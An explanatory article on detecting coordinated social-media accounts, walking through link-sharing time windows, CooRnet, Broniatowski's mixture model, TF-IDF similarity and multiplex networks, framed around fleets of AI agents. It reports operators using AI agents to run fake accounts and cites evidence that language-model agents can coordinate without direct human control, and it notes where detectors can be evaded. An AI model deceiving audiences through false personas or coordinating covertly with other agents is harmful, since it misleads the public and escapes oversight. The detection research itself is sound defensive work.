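# Detecting coordinated fleets of AI agents from near-simultaneous sharing and automation scores

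## Coordination, automation and deception as separate properties

Researchers who look for coordinated accounts on social media compare which links the accounts publicly post, when they post them, and in what words. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) surveys 84 papers and dates the surge of interest to 2018, when Facebook introduced the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior". Researchers who then studied misinformation about COVID-19 looked for accounts that posted the same link within seconds of each other, accounts that shared unusually similar sets of sources, and accounts that a scoring program rated as probably automated.

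These methods were developed when suspect accounts were usually run by simple scripts or people hired to post. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out tasks, such as running a social media account, with little human input. The New York Times reported in autumn 2026 that operators in Iran, China and Israel had set hundreds of agents to open fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and coordinate their posts (carried by ChinaTechNews as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, 2026). Can the traces left by accounts that share links together reveal such a fleet, meaning many AI agents working towards one operator's goal?

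The answer depends partly on whether the traces are evidence of coordination, automation or deception. These properties overlap but are not the same. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, who helped build the widely used bot-detection program Botometer, make a similar point about "bot", "fake account" and "spam account". In Nieman Lab's *How many bots are on Twitter?* (2022), they complain that people use these terms interchangeably even though the categories only overlap.

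*Coordination* means accounts acting together more than independent behaviour would explain. It may be open or hidden, and the accounts may be run by people or software. *Automation* means that software carries out some or all of an account's actions. *Inauthentic behaviour* means deceiving others about who runs an account or whether several accounts are independent.

Coordination, automation and deception can each occur alone. If a publisher openly owns a dozen local news pages and its editors post each big story to all of them within a minute, they are coordinating without deceiving anyone or needing a bot. Real newsrooms behave this way. *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook?* (Rogers and Righetti, 2025) describes editorial networks around the German weekly FOCUS and the tabloid TAG24 that shared links during the 2021 election much as the more controversial Epoch Times did.

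A weather bot that posts storm warnings under its own name is automated but neither coordinated nor deceptive. Yang and Menczer count disaster alerts among the useful jobs bots do, and Twitter's *Bot or not* (2020) defines a bot as "an automated account — nothing more or less".

Someone paid to praise a politician under an invented name, typing every word by hand, is engaged in deception without coordination or automation. If someone hires fifty such people and gives them the same talking points, the deception is also coordinated, but still not automated. Twitter has had staff whose job included distinguishing between automated accounts, people paid to behave like bots, and people who merely resemble bots.

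These properties are harder to separate in real cases. Yang and Menczer describe "cyborg" accounts, which are controlled jointly by software and people, and users who "donate" their passwords to an organisation that posts on their behalf. Deception also doesn't imply harm. Participants in the Arab Spring hid their identities online to escape government reprisals, and Mannocci and colleagues class their coordination as inauthentic but largely harmless.

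A fleet of AI agents posing as ordinary citizens would be coordinated, automated and deceptive. No signal measures all three properties. Link sharing can indicate coordination and an automation score can indicate automation, but neither directly indicates deception. Mannocci and colleagues note that researchers commonly use bot scores to estimate how inauthentic a coordinated group is. However, an honest weather bot could score high, and a paid impostor typing by hand could score low.

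### What outsiders see and what platforms see

Mannocci and colleagues describe each action by four fields: its type, target, content and time. When one user reposts another, the target is the account that wrote the original post. Every action has a type and a time, but an ordinary new post has no target and a follow has no content. These fields, along with the name of the acting account, are more or less everything an outside researcher has. Detection relies on actions because they are usually visible, whereas people can misrepresent themselves and conceal their intent.

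The platform has far more data than outsiders do. It can record the device and IP address behind each login, and the phone number or email given at sign-up. Two accounts that never post the same link may still log in from one phone, and only the platform would know. Twitter emphasized this gap in 2020, when it attacked outside bot-detection tools for judging accounts on public details such as name, posting rate and profile location. The company was defending its own record, but the limitation is real, and Yang and Menczer concede that it hinders outsiders.

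The boundary between the two kinds of data can change. In November 2025 X began to show the country where an account is based, the date it joined and its changes of username. X had not previously disclosed these details, according to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025). Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, looked up accounts that posed as British citizens commenting on Scottish independence. Linvill's team had long suspected that Iran's government controlled them. One was now labelled "Connected via Iran Android App", according to Michigan Public's *X's new location feature sparks controversy, but is the data reliable?* (2025).

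The same article reports that X's location labels can be wrong. X placed three NBC journalists in countries they had only visited, and it labelled an account as connected through the United Kingdom app store although its owner appears to be a man in Gaza. Software that masks a user's location can also make the label wrong. Linvill seems to have used the data appropriately, to strengthen a suspicion that already had other grounds. Human Rights Watch objects to disclosing users' locations at all, because it exposes people who have reason to fear their governments.

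### From shared links to a network of accounts

Researchers who have only public records start from the *co-action*, in which two accounts do the same thing to the same item, such as sharing the same link. Each type of co-action, such as sharing a link, using a hashtag or reposting, is a *modality*. A single co-action is very weak evidence of coordination, since thousands of strangers may share a big story in the same minute. Repeated co-actions between the same accounts are stronger evidence.

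Researchers usually start by listing which accounts took part in which actions. They then link any two accounts that share an action, often only if both acted within a time window, the longest gap that still counts as synchronised. The more often the two accounts coincide, the stronger the link. Removing the weak links leaves a *coordination network*, a graph of accounts whose behaviour is unusually alike, and tight clusters in it are candidate groups. The method assumes that legitimate users typically show some individuality in what they do online, an assumption that *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) states explicitly.

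According to *TeleTwin* (2026), attention shifted from individual accounts to coordination because sophisticated operations mix automated accounts with human-run ones. Unlike judging accounts singly, mapping the ties between them can link a script to a paid human if the two keep sharing the same things, but it can't show which account is automated.

Two measures of how well any such detector performs are *precision*, the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, and *recall*, the share of the campaign's accounts that the detector flags. Suppose a campaign runs 200 accounts, and a detector flags 100 accounts, of which 80 belong to the campaign. Precision is 80/100, or 80%, and recall is 80/200, or 40%.

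A looser detector might catch all 200 campaign accounts but also flag 1% of the 99,800 innocent ones. Recall would rise to 100%, but the 998 false positives would lower precision to 200/1,198, about 17%. When campaign accounts are rare, even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged accounts are innocent. Recall is also hard to compute because it requires a full list of the campaign's accounts, which outsiders seldom have.

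Both numbers also depend on what the researcher was trying to find. Rogers and Righetti looked for highly coordinated Facebook accounts, and set a demanding threshold of at least 23 shared links, each posted within a minute. They found 743 accounts (59 Pages and 684 Groups) in 19 networks. Some networks belonged to media groups. Others pushed online gambling or scams, shared memes for or against politicians, or spread advertisements through large public groups that advertisers had hijacked. Only one network, a set of anonymous Czech pages that shared material from a source classified as disinformation, counted as an influence operation.

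The method did very well at finding coordination, but only one network in nineteen was a covert influence operation. This was despite starting the search from accounts known to have shared content that Facebook's fact-checkers had rated as problematic. Its accuracy at finding deception in general falls between these two results, since the scams deceive people too. The influence operation and the media groups showed the same pattern, with nearly every account in each network sharing nearly everything. Rogers and Righetti could not separate authentic from inauthentic coordination until they looked at who the actors were.

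### What an AI agent adds to a scripted bot

A scripted bot follows prewritten instructions, such as reposting everything from a certain account or publishing a fixed message every hour. An AI agent can write fresh text for each post, choose when to act, and respond to what other people write. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, add that agents can keep a persistent identity and memory, adjust to the reactions they get, and operate on several platforms at once. They contrast this with older campaigns, which relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. The contrast matters because most detection methods look for accounts too similar to be independent.

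A campaign whose accounts use a language model is not necessarily autonomous. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes increasing levels of capability. At the lowest, people use a model to draft or translate posts. At a higher level, people direct invented personas that post aligned messages. Above that, agents adapt their messages and targets to the audience's response, with less supervision. At the highest level, which the paper treats as speculative, they also revise the campaign's intermediate goals. Fake accounts that repost central messages on a timetable are coordinated and automated, but they are not what the paper calls a malicious swarm.

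The paper finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. This is slightly at odds with the Times story, in which agents handled every stage from opening the accounts to coordinating the messages. But the Times's sources also described the campaigns as crude, and running every stage of a campaign is less demanding than adapting it as a group. The difference matters for detection because an agent that posts on a schedule leaves much the same trace as a script, regardless of how its text was written.

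Agents may also coordinate without being told to. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that language-model agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control, and studies suggesting that interacting agents can develop shared conventions on their own. If that holds on live platforms, a cluster of synchronised agents would not always be a fleet, because it might not have a single operator.

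### The dispute over "coordinated inauthentic behavior"

Facebook, now Meta, combined coordination and deception in the phrase "coordinated inauthentic behavior", which has shaped the research ever since. Its 2018 definition covered groups of pages or people who work together to mislead others about who they are or what they are doing. *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (Gleicher, 2019) announced a policy update, and the definition that came with it required fake accounts to be central to the operation.

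In June 2020, teenagers organised on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and then not turn up. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security said the company would not have acted against the effort under this policy, because the teenagers did not use fake accounts or aim to mislead Facebook users.

By 2022 the policy referred to "adversarial threat actors" who use fake accounts to influence public debate. Rogers and Righetti argue that this narrowing lets much manufactured attention stay on the platform. The term once covered spam networks. Its early wording might also have covered the Daily Wire's Facebook Pages, which had grassroots-sounding names and shared the US media company's posts without disclosing the connection. Rogers and Righetti suggest that such networks have become "authentic enough" for Meta, and that the narrower term helps the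 company deflect charges of political bias. Their evidence is the wording of the policies and which networks were still online, so it does not show how Meta assessed any particular network.

Meta has since changed the wording again, making the definition broader in one respect and narrower in another. Its current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, no longer requires a coordinated operation to primarily seek to manipulate public debate, so on a plain reading, a purely commercial operation could now qualify. The policy does require sophisticated deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic.

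But Meta's broader rule against inauthentic behaviour now covers less. An earlier version prohibited using inauthentic accounts and pages to deceive people about the popularity of content or about who owns or controls a page. Meta has since removed both from its list of prohibited deceptions, although undisclosed ownership is the complaint against the Daily Wire's Pages. Confusingly, a shorter definition elsewhere on Meta's site still refers to manipulating public debate.

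None of these definitions depends on whether the accounts are automated. A fleet of AI agents using false identities would break the rule for the same reason as an office of hired people using them, and a fleet that openly declared its operator would not break it merely by using AI.

In *Attributing coordinated social media manipulation*, Thiele, Milzner and colleagues (2025) prefer "coordinated social media manipulation" to "coordinated inauthentic behavior". They define it as orchestrated activity by multiple accounts to make content more visible and deceive audiences. According to the research notes *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, they object that "inauthenticity" confuses deception with the intent to manipulate, which they see as the real problem, and that it fits badly on platforms where everyone uses a pseudonym.

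Mannocci and colleagues go further and define coordinated behaviour neutrally, as a group of users acting in ways that reinforce one another in pursuit of some intent, good or bad. After finding a group, the analyst separately assesses whether it is authentic, whether it does harm, how centrally it is directed and how it changes over time.

Working this way helps when a study covers several platforms, because platforms can judge the same campaign differently. Google and Twitter each removed accounts linked to Spamouflage, a Chinese propaganda campaign against Hong Kong's pro-democracy movement, as part of an influence or information operation. Reddit found low-quality, one-sided content but no breach of its rules. A researcher who treated these verdicts as the truth would have to count detecting the campaign as correct on Twitter and as a false positive on Reddit.

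Intent is still a weak point in the neutral definition. Mannocci and colleagues acknowledge that observers usually have to infer it, and that sports fans may act in concert without having agreed on a goal. A working detector therefore measures similarity and leaves intent to be assessed later. Friends who post about the environment at the same political moment, an example from Twitter, are coordinating in this sense, and a good detector should find them. In *Navigating Coordination and Inauthentic Behaviour*, Giglietto, Graham and Righetti (2026) include the silencing of activists among the risks of treating such a finding as proof of manipulation.

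## How near-simultaneous link sharing is detected

Timing is the easiest kind of similarity to measure. Unrelated Facebook pages often share the same news story, but they seldom do so within seconds of each other, and repeated near-simultaneous sharing is even rarer. Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues (2020) based a detection method on this observation in *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media* and released it as CooRnet, a free R package.

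CooRnet was written for data from CrowdTangle, a Meta-owned tool that tracked public posts on Facebook and Instagram. The data cover pages, public groups and verified profiles, called "entities". An entity is the place where a link appears, so when someone posts a link in a group, the entity is the group rather than the person.

### Estimating the time window

The analyst first chooses a set of links and collects the public shares of each one. To study Italy's 2018 general election and 2019 European election, Giglietto and colleagues gathered political news stories from the six months before each vote, 84,815 for 2018 and 164,760 for 2019. They then collected the shares each story received in the week after publication, which came to 107,842 shares by 6,217 entities for 2018 and 222,877 shares by 8,148 entities for 2019.

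The next task is to decide how quick a share must be to look suspicious. The code of CooRnet's *estimate_coord_interval* function works this out from the data:

1. Drop links with only one share, and measure how long each remaining link took to get its second share.
2. Keep the 10% of links whose second share came fastest.
3. Measure how long each of these took to pass half of its total shares. The median of those times is the window.

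Suppose the fastest tenth consists of five links, which passed the halfway mark after 8, 15, 30, 45 and 600 seconds. The median is 30 seconds, however slow the slowest link is, so two shares of a link within about 30 seconds of each other count as near-simultaneous. If the median is zero, CooRnet uses one second instead.

CooRnet estimates the time window from the data, so it varies between studies. The window was 30 seconds for links posted before Italy's 2022 election and 71 seconds for the pandemic posts in *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans’ narrative framing fan the spread*.

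A drawback of this flexibility is that CooRnet returns a window even when nobody is coordinating, because every dataset has a fastest tenth. The halfway mark is also less informative when links get few shares. The Italian stories that anyone shared averaged about three shares each. If a story has two or three shares, the second takes it past halfway, so step 3 measures the same short gap that got the story selected in step 2.

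### Why a pair must coincide repeatedly

For each link, CooRnet then looks for entities that posted it at nearly the same time. In the code, the *get_coord_shares* function divides time into consecutive blocks, each as long as the window, and pairs entities whose shares fall in the same block. This misses some close pairs. With 30-second blocks, shares at 1 and 29 seconds count as near-simultaneous, but shares at 29 and 31 seconds don't, because a new block starts at 30 seconds. If the boundaries fall at random, they will separate two shares ten seconds apart about a third of the time.

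Each time two entities appear in the same block, the tie between them gets stronger. By default, CooRnet keeps only ties above the 90th percentile of strength. In the Italian data, a pair therefore needed more than four near-simultaneous shares in 2018 and more than three in 2019. The entities that remain connected form the coordinated networks.

The repetition threshold in *CooRnet* (Giglietto, Righetti et al., 2021) is meant to avoid false positives from entities that happen to share a link at about the same time. Suppose two independent pages post 20 of the same stories, and each story has a 5% chance of landing in the same time window by accident. The chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the chance of five or more is about 0.26%. Among 10,000 such pairs, requiring one match would flag about 6,400, while requiring five would flag about 26.

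This calculation assumes that a match on one story does not make a match on the next more likely. This assumption is wrong if both pages follow the same news agency or react to the same alerts, because whatever made them coincide once will probably do so again. Raising the threshold does much less to remove such pairs.

The 90th percentile is also a relative threshold, so the pairs that coincide most often will usually pass it, even if they are not coordinating. Analysts can choose a stricter level. *A Workflow to Detect, Monitor, and Update Lists of Coordinated Social Media Accounts* (Giglietto, Marino and colleagues, 2023) used the 99.5th percentile for the 2022 election, which required at least 26 rapid shares.

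### Results from the Italian elections

Giglietto and colleagues found 24 coordinated networks with 82 entities in 2018, and 92 networks with 606 entities in 2019. Of these 116 networks, 73 had only two entities. The researchers describe their time window as conservative, and think the entities they found may be the core of larger networks.

The totals should not be read as a count of the networks that existed. An earlier report on the same two elections, *Understanding Coordinated and Inauthentic Link Sharing Behavior on Facebook* (Giglietto, Righetti and Marino, 2019), found only 10 networks with 28 entities in 2018 and 50 networks with 143 entities in 2019. Different thresholds may explain the gap. According to the later paper, some arbitrariness in setting them was unavoidable.

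To test whether coordinated entities were also bad sources, the researchers checked them against a list of 87 Facebook pages that the campaign group Avaaz had identified as spreading problematic information. In 2018, 11% of the coordinated entities were on the list, compared with 1% of the others. In 2019, the figures were 6.8% and 0.3%.

These are big differences, but they give little indication of how many of the listed pages CooRnet caught. Working backwards from the paper's percentages and odds ratios suggests that CooRnet flagged 9 of the 44 listed pages in the 2018 election data (about 20%) and 41 of the 63 in the 2019 election data (about 65%). Neither figure is a true measure of recall, because a page can spread falsehoods without coordinating with anyone.

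The link between coordination and unreliable websites is weaker. In the manuscript, 39% of coordinated shares in 2018 led to sites on fact-checkers' blacklists, against 5% of other shares, but in 2019 the figures were nearly equal, at 4.87% and 4.53%. The published version of *It takes a village to manipulate the media*, as summarised on Giglietto's research site, compares entities instead of individual shares and uses a longer blacklist. In that version, coordinated entities shared problematic domains 1.79 times as often as other entities in 2018 and 2.22 times as often in 2019, so the gap is smaller than the manuscript's for 2018 and larger for 2019. Comparing entities is probably safer, because a few prolific pages can account for many shares.

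The study's evidence of deception came from people looking at profiles and cover photos. In 2018, 27% of the networks consisted entirely of entities that presented themselves as non-political, although all of them shared political news. In 2019 this fell to 19%, while the share of networks that mixed political and non-political entities rose from 29% to 64%. Less openly political networks tended to concentrate more of their shares on a few websites (rank correlations of −0.76 in 2018 and −0.63 in 2019). Some networks promoted a single site. Giglietto and colleagues infer that the openly political networks had mainly ideological motives and the others mainly commercial ones.

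All these results come from data that excludes entities Facebook had removed for breaking its rules, because those entities also disappeared from CrowdTangle. The researchers therefore can't rule out having missed entire networks.

### When two groups are really one person

The 2022 study shows why the difference between an entity and a person matters. Giglietto, Marino and colleagues ran CooRnet on 73,842 links from political posts and found 435 coordinated accounts, nearly all of them Facebook pages and public groups. One large cluster, which unofficially supported the populist Five Star Movement, grew to 90 entities during the campaign, 89 of them groups.

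Many of these groups received the same content within a very short time because a few very active members were posting it to one group after another. A strong tie between two groups may therefore come from one enthusiastic supporter posting to both. CooRnet correctly detects that the two groups' shares are not independent, but the number of entities in the cluster is a poor measure of how many people are posting.

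The same study used a script that ran every six hours. It collected the most successful recent posts from accounts already on the list, searched for other accounts posting the same material, and recorded any that did so in a coordinated way. The script looked for shared links, near-identical messages and images containing the same text. Accounts that turned up repeatedly joined the list. This lets an analyst follow a campaign as it recruits or replaces accounts, but the search can only start from accounts and content that someone has already chosen to watch.

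Many people can share links quickly without central direction. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans’ narrative framing fan the spread* interprets its clusters as highly mobilised communities who pay attention to each other and to the news, and cautions that the ties between them do not necessarily show explicit coordination. Panayiotou and colleagues (2026) also note that grassroots mobilisation and orchestrated manipulation can produce the same timing patterns.

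CooRnet's dependence on CrowdTangle became a problem when Meta was reported to be discontinuing the tool. But the same idea can be applied to other data. *CooRTweet* (Righetti and Balluff, 2025) presents a related R package that detects several kinds of coordinated action and returns the network of users involved.

### Broniatowski's mixture model

CooRnet's window depends on two round numbers, the fastest 10% of links and the halfway mark. In *Towards Statistical Foundations for Detecting Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on Facebook*, Broniatowski (2021) tried to find a window with a firmer statistical basis. He ran eight CrowdTangle searches in March 2021, five on health topics and three with no keywords. For every link that appeared more than once, he measured the seconds between successive shares.

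Broniatowski then fitted a mixture model to each search. A mixture model treats a set of numbers as a blend of simpler distributions and estimates each one's average and share of the data. He used six Poisson distributions per search, a number he chose by looking at a graph of the gaps.

Two components recurred in all eight searches, averaging 14.15 and 39.94 seconds across them. He took the faster component to represent coordinated sharing and the slower one uncoordinated sharing, and set the cut-off between them at 25 seconds.

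This leaves out most of the gaps in the three searches without keywords, where the two components together accounted for only 30% to 36%. Most of the rest belonged to even faster components, some averaging less than a second. It's also unclear why a gap of 40 seconds should represent independent behaviour, since two pages that always share the same links 40 seconds apart would look suspicious to most people.

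The model gives each gap a score. A Poisson distribution with mean μ assigns a gap of x seconds the probability

P(x) = e^(−μ) · μ^x / x!

The score is the log-odds, meaning the natural logarithm of the probability under the fast component minus the logarithm of the probability under the slow one. The x! terms cancel, which leaves a straight line:

score = (39.94 − 14.15) + x · ln(14.15 / 39.94) = 25.79 − 1.038x

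A gap of 10 seconds scores +15.4 and a gap of 40 seconds scores −15.7. The score reaches zero at about 24.9 seconds, which matches the 25-second cut-off. The formula leaves out the weights of the two mixture components (59.25% fast and 40.75% slow), but including them would move the zero point only to 25.2 seconds.

Broniatowski next uses a t-test to check whether the average score for each pair of entities is above zero by more than chance variation would explain. Suppose two pages have shared the same four links, with gaps of 5, 12, 20 and 30 seconds. The scores are +20.6, +13.3, +5.0 and −5.3, with an average of +8.4. The positive average suggests coordination, but with only four gaps the p-value is about 0.11, so the pair would not pass the usual 0.05 threshold. To pass, a pair must repeatedly share links close together, and must do so more times if its timing is erratic.

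When thousands of pairs are tested at a threshold of 0.05, some will pass by chance: up to 500 of 10,000 pairs that aren't really fast could do so. The Holm-Bonferroni procedure corrects for this by ranking the p-values from smallest to largest. With 10,000 pairs, the smallest must be below 0.05/10,000, the next below 0.05/9,999, and so on until one fails. This limits the chance of even one false positive to 5% if the assumptions of the t-test hold.

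Because the score is a linear function of the time gap between shares, averaging a pair's scores is equivalent to averaging its gaps. The t-test therefore checks whether the pair's average gap is reliably below 24.9 seconds. A pair that passes is very probably fast, but the correction for false positives gives no assurance that it is coordinating. Two independent pages that react quickly to the same news feed could pass every time.

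Averaging also makes the test sensitive to a single slow share. If two pages share each of nine links 5 seconds apart and a tenth 10 minutes apart, their average gap is 64.5 seconds, so they fail the test. With a 30-second window and the 2018 repetition threshold, CooRnet would almost certainly connect them, because it counts the fast shares and ignores the slow one. Broniatowski's approach avoids flagging pages that are only occasionally quick, but it can miss coordinated pages that are occasionally late.

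### Does the Poisson assumption suit waiting times?

The Poisson distribution is probably the wrong model for the time between shares of a link. It usually describes how many events happen in a fixed period, such as the number of calls to a switchboard in an hour. If events happen at random at a steady rate, the waiting times between them follow an exponential distribution. Broniatowski justifies the Poisson by treating each second as an opportunity for someone to share the link. But if the chance of a share is the same every second, the waiting times follow a geometric distribution, which is the equivalent of the exponential for whole seconds.

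If waiting times followed a Poisson distribution with an average of 40 seconds, about two-thirds of them would fall within roughly 6 seconds of that average. Exponential waiting times with the same average are most often short and occasionally very long. The chance of a gap of 10 seconds or less is 22% under the exponential distribution and roughly one in 60 million under the Poisson.

The Poisson model greatly overstates how much evidence one short gap provides. The table compares the scores with those from two exponential distributions that have the same averages.

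| Gap in seconds | Score with Poisson distributions | Score with exponential distributions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +20.6 | +0.81 |
| 10 | +15.4 | +0.58 |
| 20 | +5.0 | +0.13 |
| 25 | −0.2 | −0.10 |
| 40 | −15.7 | −0.79 |

A 10-second gap is about 5 million times more likely under the fast component than under the slow one if the components are Poisson distributions, but only 1.8 times more likely if they are exponential.

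This hardly affects which pairs the full test flags. The exponential score is also a straight line, and it crosses zero at 22.7 seconds instead of 24.9. A t-test depends on how large the average is relative to the spread, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor does not change the result. However, an analyst who used the score of a single gap as evidence would be badly misled.

A more serious worry is that the two components may not correspond to real types of behaviour. A Poisson curve is narrow, so it takes several of them to cover a broad distribution with a long tail. In the search for vaccine keywords, the fitted averages were 0.38, 13, 44, 98, 179 and 377 seconds, a spread one would expect from fitting narrow curves to a single long tail. Averages near 14 and 40 seconds turned up in every search, which is some evidence that the components are real, but long tails of similar shape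 would also produce similar averages. Broniatowski reports no comparison with an exponential or other long-tailed model that could settle the matter.

He does not measure precision or recall either. He lists five highly connected entities from each of several searches, and many are local news outlets. In the search for vaccine keywords, they were Micromedia Publications, The Brick Times, The Manchester Times, The Jackson Times and The Toms River Times. In a broader search on vaccine-preventable illnesses, all five had titles made up of "Current in" and a place name, such as Zionsville or Carmel. In the COVID-19 search, they were Gi National News and its pages for Dudley, Leicester, Oxford and Aberdeen.

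Broniatowski thinks this pattern suggests content passed down from the top, which seems right. The other searches found Vietnamese gambling groups with nearly identical names, pages devoted to pimple-popping videos, and groups for residents of neighbouring districts of Kuala Lumpur. The method evidently finds entities that belong together, and their names alone are often enough to confirm it. But it doesn't show whether any of them deceived people, a difficulty Rogers and Righetti also met four years later.

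### Combining speed with frequency

CooRnet counts how often two pages share the same link within a short time of each other. A pair can score highly because it is consistently fast, or because it shares so many links that some are bound to fall close together. Two pages that share hundreds of the same links, usually hours apart, could therefore score as high as two that share only three links, each within five seconds.

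In *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025), Yunkang Yang, Broniatowski and colleagues base their detection method on "highly regular statistical patterns in the speed and frequency of sharing". They criticise existing methods for relying primarily on when accounts post, which is easy to change. They aim for a model that researchers can test, interpret and recalibrate for other platforms and periods.

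They applied and validated the approach on 11.2 million link posts from 16,169 Facebook pages. These were the most popular English-language pages that had mentioned at least one of the top eight US politicians, and they produced more than 91% of all user engagement in that category. This is excellent coverage for a study of what American audiences see, but it is less informative about new accounts with few followers, which a list of the most popular pages would leave out. A fleet of AI agents could easily start as such accounts, and many of the agents might post as individual users instead of running pages.

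## Comparing what accounts share, within and across platforms

Methods based on near-simultaneous sharing miss accounts that share the same unusual links hours or days apart. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general approach that can compare accounts on almost anything they do in public, with or without a time window.

### Weighting and comparing shared links

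One version, which they used for retweets, ignores timing altogether. The analyst takes these steps:

1. List what each account shared, leaving out accounts that shared too little to judge.
2. Weight the items so that rare ones count for more than popular ones.
3. Calculate a similarity score for each pair of accounts.
4. Keep only the highest-scoring pairs.
5. Treat accounts that are still connected, directly or through other accounts, as a group.

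The weighting in step 2 comes from text search. TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", picks out words that are common in one document but rare in others. Here, accounts take the place of documents and shared items take the place of words. If an account shares an item k times, and n of the N accounts in the data share it at all, a common version of the formula is

weight = k · ln(N / n)

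An item that every account shares gets a weight of zero, because ln(1) = 0.

Suppose we compare 1,000 accounts by the website domains they link to, as pandemic researchers also did. Domain A is popular, while B and C are obscure. Accounts X and Y link to all three, and account Z links only to A.

| Domain | Accounts linking to it | ln(N / n) | X's links | X's weight | Y's links | Y's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
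| A | 500 | 0.69 | 8 | 5.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| B | 10 | 4.61 | 2 | 9.2 | 2 | 9.2 |
| C | 5 | 5.30 | 1 | 5.3 | 1 | 5.3 |

Step 3 uses cosine similarity, which compares the proportions in two lists of weights and ignores their overall size. It runs from 0, when two accounts have nothing in common, to 1, when their proportions are identical:

similarity = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² · √Σyᵢ²)

For X and Y, the numerator is about 120.6 and the denominator is 11.99 × 10.72, so they score 0.94. X and Z score 0.46, because all they share is a domain that half the accounts link to. Raw counts would reverse the ranking, with X scoring 0.96 against Z and 0.84 against Y.

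If the analyst keeps only pairs that score at least 0.95, X and Y will not be connected, even though they link to the same two obscure sites equally often. Their score is below 0.95 only because X links to the popular site more.

TF-IDF also doesn't lower the score of two accounts that link only to A. They score a perfect 1.00, however popular A is, because each account's list consists entirely of A, which is why step 1 matters. In their study of retweets, Pacheco and colleagues dropped accounts with fewer than ten retweets, so that no pair could score highly just because both had retweeted the same viral post.

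### Choosing the cut-off

The retweet study covered 11,669 Twitter accounts that had discussed the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that became a target of disinformation during Syria's civil war. The researchers kept the strongest 0.5% of the ties between accounts, rather than using a fixed score as the cutoff. They highlight two of the resulting groups, one that retweeted messages supporting the White Helmets and one that retweeted messages against them.

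When they checked accounts by hand, precision was high no matter how many retweets they required. Their explanation is that any accounts with many retweets in common are suspicious in that context. This is close to circular, because the method flagged the accounts for having retweets in common. Committed supporters of either side could easily retweet the same posts without coordinating.

A percentage cut-off has the same weakness as CooRnet's percentile threshold, because there is always a top 0.5%. A fixed score is no better, because, as Mannocci and colleagues write in their survey, scores are distributed differently across datasets, so a threshold suited to one can't simply be reused on another. They also complain that analysts usually choose thresholds arbitrarily.

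Researchers can at least check whether their results depend on the exact cut-off. *Information Pathways in Online Science Communication* (2026), another study of shared retweets, reports that its coordinated network kept the same structure with cut-offs of 0.5% and 2%. In that network, 96.4% of accounts were what the study calls contrarian, compared with about 29% of other accounts. The stable structure suggests that the cluster is real, but the high share of contrarian accounts leaves open whether its members were coordinating or just agreed with each other.

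### Names, pictures and hashtags

Pacheco and colleagues applied the same framework to four other kinds of behaviour on Twitter, including the reuse of usernames. They found 7,879 accounts that had used a name also used by another account, including six accounts that passed seven names between them. Two of these names were @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and the accounts seem to have been trying to raise money from both sides.

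One study compared images by their colour profiles, so that a copy with slightly different brightness or cropping would still match. In tweets about the Hong Kong protests, this method found three groups totalling 315 accounts, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

They also looked for accounts that used the same sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. They reasoned that an operator might have a language model paraphrase each message, but that the paraphrases would probably keep the hashtags needed to reach the intended audience. In tweets from around the time of the 2018 US midterm elections, they found 1,809 accounts with matching sequences. On the day they examined most closely, the largest group was 404 accounts posting through "Backfire Trump", an app that sent tweets about gun deaths on its users' behalf. The study shows that hashtag sequences can expose automated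 messages, but it didn't test the method on text from a language model.

The remaining study compared when 887,239 accounts posted, using half-hour blocks, to look for people inflating the price of cryptocurrencies. Precision was low because many of the accounts it found were posting about other things, though those accounts also seemed to be coordinated, mostly for spam or advertising.

The researchers had bot scores for the username, image and hashtag studies. In two of these studies, most of the coordinated accounts had low scores, meaning they looked more like humans than bots.

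### Combining several kinds of co-action

A detector that looks only at links will miss accounts that coordinate only in other ways. In *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior*, Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues (2025) compared five modalities on Twitter (retweets, replies, mentions, hashtags and links) to test how much the choice of modality matters.

The study used two datasets. One has 11.3 million tweets from the month before the UK's 2019 general election. The other covers 2009 to 2018 and contains 3,293 accounts that Twitter had tied to a Russian information operation, and 31,303 control accounts that used the same hashtags on the same days. Pairs of accounts were scored with TF-IDF and cosine similarity, only within time windows of six hours for the UK data and a week for the Russian data.

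In the UK data, retweets and mentions revealed the same large groups. Only one group appeared in both retweets and links, while seven appeared only in links and four only in retweets. Replies had no large groups in common with retweets. An analyst who collects only links could therefore miss most of the groups that show up in retweets, and it is hard to know in advance which type of activity will be most useful.

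Links were also a weak signal for the Russian campaign. Removing weak ties eliminated 77% of the campaign's accounts from the link network but only 35% from the mention network. This may be partly because the Russian dataset disguises each link to protect privacy, so two accounts matched only if they had shared exactly the same page. For the UK election, the researchers could compare whole domains.

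The loosest rule for combining the five modalities connects two accounts if they match on any of them, which left 39,646 accounts in the UK network and 6,921 in the Russian one. The strictest requires a match on all five, which left 257 and 6 accounts, respectively. The strict rule may well find accounts that are extremely likely to be coordinating, but it discards nearly the entire campaign in the Russian data.

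Mannocci and colleagues prefer a multiplex network, in which each modality is a separate layer, and look for groups across all the layers at once. Merging the layers into a single network discards information about how two accounts are connected, and in most of their tests it also lost more of the groups found in individual modalities than the multiplex network did. In the Russian data, the Louvain algorithm, which is widely used for finding groups, found 40 groups of campaign accounts in the multiplex network, substantially more than in the merged network.

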